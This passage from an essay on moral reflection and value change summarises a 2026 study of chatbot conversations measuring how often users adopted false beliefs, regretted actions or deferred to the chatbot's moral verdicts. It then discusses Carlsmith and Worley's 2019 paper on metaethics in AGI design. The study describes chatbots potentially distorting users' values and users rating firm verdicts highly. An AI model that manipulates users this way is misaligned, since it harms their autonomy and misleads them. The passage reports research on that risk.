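Researchers have to draw the same distinction when they study influence on real people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, an AI chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation might give users false beliefs, lead them to value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or get them to act against their own values. To protect privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations. In a comparison with human ratings, over 95% of the classifications were within one step on a four-step severity scale.

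Sharma and colleagues regard values as personal, something each person has to discover for herself, so they ask whether a value judgement is authentic, not whether it is true. A user who changes her moral position counts as having learned something if she has thought about what the chatbot said and feels that the new view is her own. They treat "I've decided" as a sign of learning and "you convinced me" as a sign of distortion. Changing her view because the chatbot corrected a factual misunderstanding isn't distortion either. They count a value judgement as actually distorted only if the user took on a value from the conversation and then expressed regret or disowned it because of the chatbot's influence.

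Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had a severe *potential* for distorted value judgement, for example because users treated the chatbot's moral judgement as better than their own. These users typically asked for verdicts on themselves or people they knew, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely argued with the answers. The researchers found no cases in this sample that met their definition of *actual* value judgement distortion. By comparison, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had been led into an action they regretted.

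Sharma and colleagues warn against reading much into the zero. Users may regret something months later and never tell the chatbot, or may never realise it influenced them. Their definition also has the weakness of Frankfurt's test. If a chatbot had talked Mara into her indifference so thoroughly that she had no regrets, the classifier would have recorded no distortion, or marked the case as unknown.

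The researchers could identify false beliefs without users expressing regret. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it, but the classifier could compare what they said with known facts. It had no such standard for values, so premise (3) of the old objection became a problem of research design. The researchers could have decided which values were right, but they didn't want to impose values on anyone. They recommend that future work follow the same users over time, which would at least show who had changed.

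Users' approval at the time is not a reliable sign of improvement. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgement received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average in conversations where users had come to regret a value judgement. Users may have liked getting a firm verdict regardless of its quality.

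### Reflecting when one can't tell

A person who can't tell improvement from corruption can still reflect cautiously. One way is to take the small steps that Carlsmith's reader suggested, because the self who approves each step has to trust the next self only a little. But many small steps can add up to a large change. Mara might have lost her concern over ten years, giving slightly fewer painkillers each month, and each month's Mara might have approved of the next. So she should also occasionally compare herself with the person she was at the start, using records such as her diary and case notes.

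Other people can also help protect the altruist. Carlsmith imagines copies of a person supervising one copy who explores a risky idea. Another reader proposed that the explorers pass a lie-detector test before anyone reads their conclusions. The test would catch an explorer who was hiding something, but not one who had sincerely come to believe the idea. In ordinary life, the altruist could ask a friend to watch how she behaves after reading the novel, so the friend would not have to rely on what she says about herself.

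Keeping changes reversible also helps. Someone curious about the bliss machine could set it to switch off after a week and agree to stay away for a month before deciding whether to go back. She should not rely on being able to leave whenever she likes, because after a week she may not want to. Giving a friend the only key would be safer. But this arrangement gives the earlier self a veto, and Tom's earlier self would have used his to go on docking tails. A waiting period is a reasonable compromise, because the later self gets her way if she still wants the same thing once the most intense feelings have passed.

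People who are unsure about their values are often unsure about metaethics too. Carlsmith once thought this second uncertainty hardly mattered in practice. If careful reflection leads to independent moral truths, people should reflect carefully. If such truths exist but reflection may miss them, reflecting is still the best anyone can do. And if idealised reflection makes values correct, there is nothing else to aim for. He has since become more sceptical, partly because "reflect carefully" doesn't describe a definite procedure. The metaethical question also affects how people reflect. For a realist, the stopped watch is a reason to distrust Mara's sudden change, while a subjectivist may see only a new starting point.

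In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) looks for the safest metaethical assumption because he thinks nobody can reliably establish which one is true. His concern is how to design artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and how it should handle conflicts between human values. He thinks that trusting a design that fails would be far worse than rejecting one that would have worked, so designers should prefer assumptions that make the first mistake less likely.

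Worley imagines that Alice prefers cake and wants nobody else to have any, and that Bob feels the same way about pie. If there are no moral facts, a system could give Alice the cake and Bob the pie. But a system built on realism might mistake the Golden Rule for a moral fact and deny Alice cake because she wants others to go without it, and deny Bob pie for the same reason. If the Golden Rule is a moral fact but the designers have assumed anti-realism, the system would look for values that Alice and Bob share and might settle on fairness, which would only sometimes lead it to do what the Golden Rule requires. Worley considers this the smaller error, because moral facts could still influence the system through people's values. He thinks it safest to build a system that assumes neither view, which could adopt fairness provisionally and keep looking for moral facts.

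His advice to stay open to both views is sensible, but the comparison is less fair to realism than it seems. The realist system does harm because it is sure of a particular moral rule, and realism doesn't require that certainty. A cautious realist system could also treat the Golden Rule as a guess. His case for anti-realism as the smaller error also depends on human values reflecting the moral facts, if there are any. In a town where everyone despised dogs, a system that learned its values from the residents would learn to ignore dogs' pain, and it might never find a reason to look further.

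Still, Mara can use his way of comparing mistakes. She may think it unlikely that dogs' pain matters, but her change of view had no apparent cause and fails most of the tests, so she has reason not to be certain. If she keeps giving painkillers while she thinks about it and the pain turns out not to matter, she will have wasted some drugs and lost some sleep. If she stops and the pain does matter, she will have left dogs in pain that she can no longer relieve.
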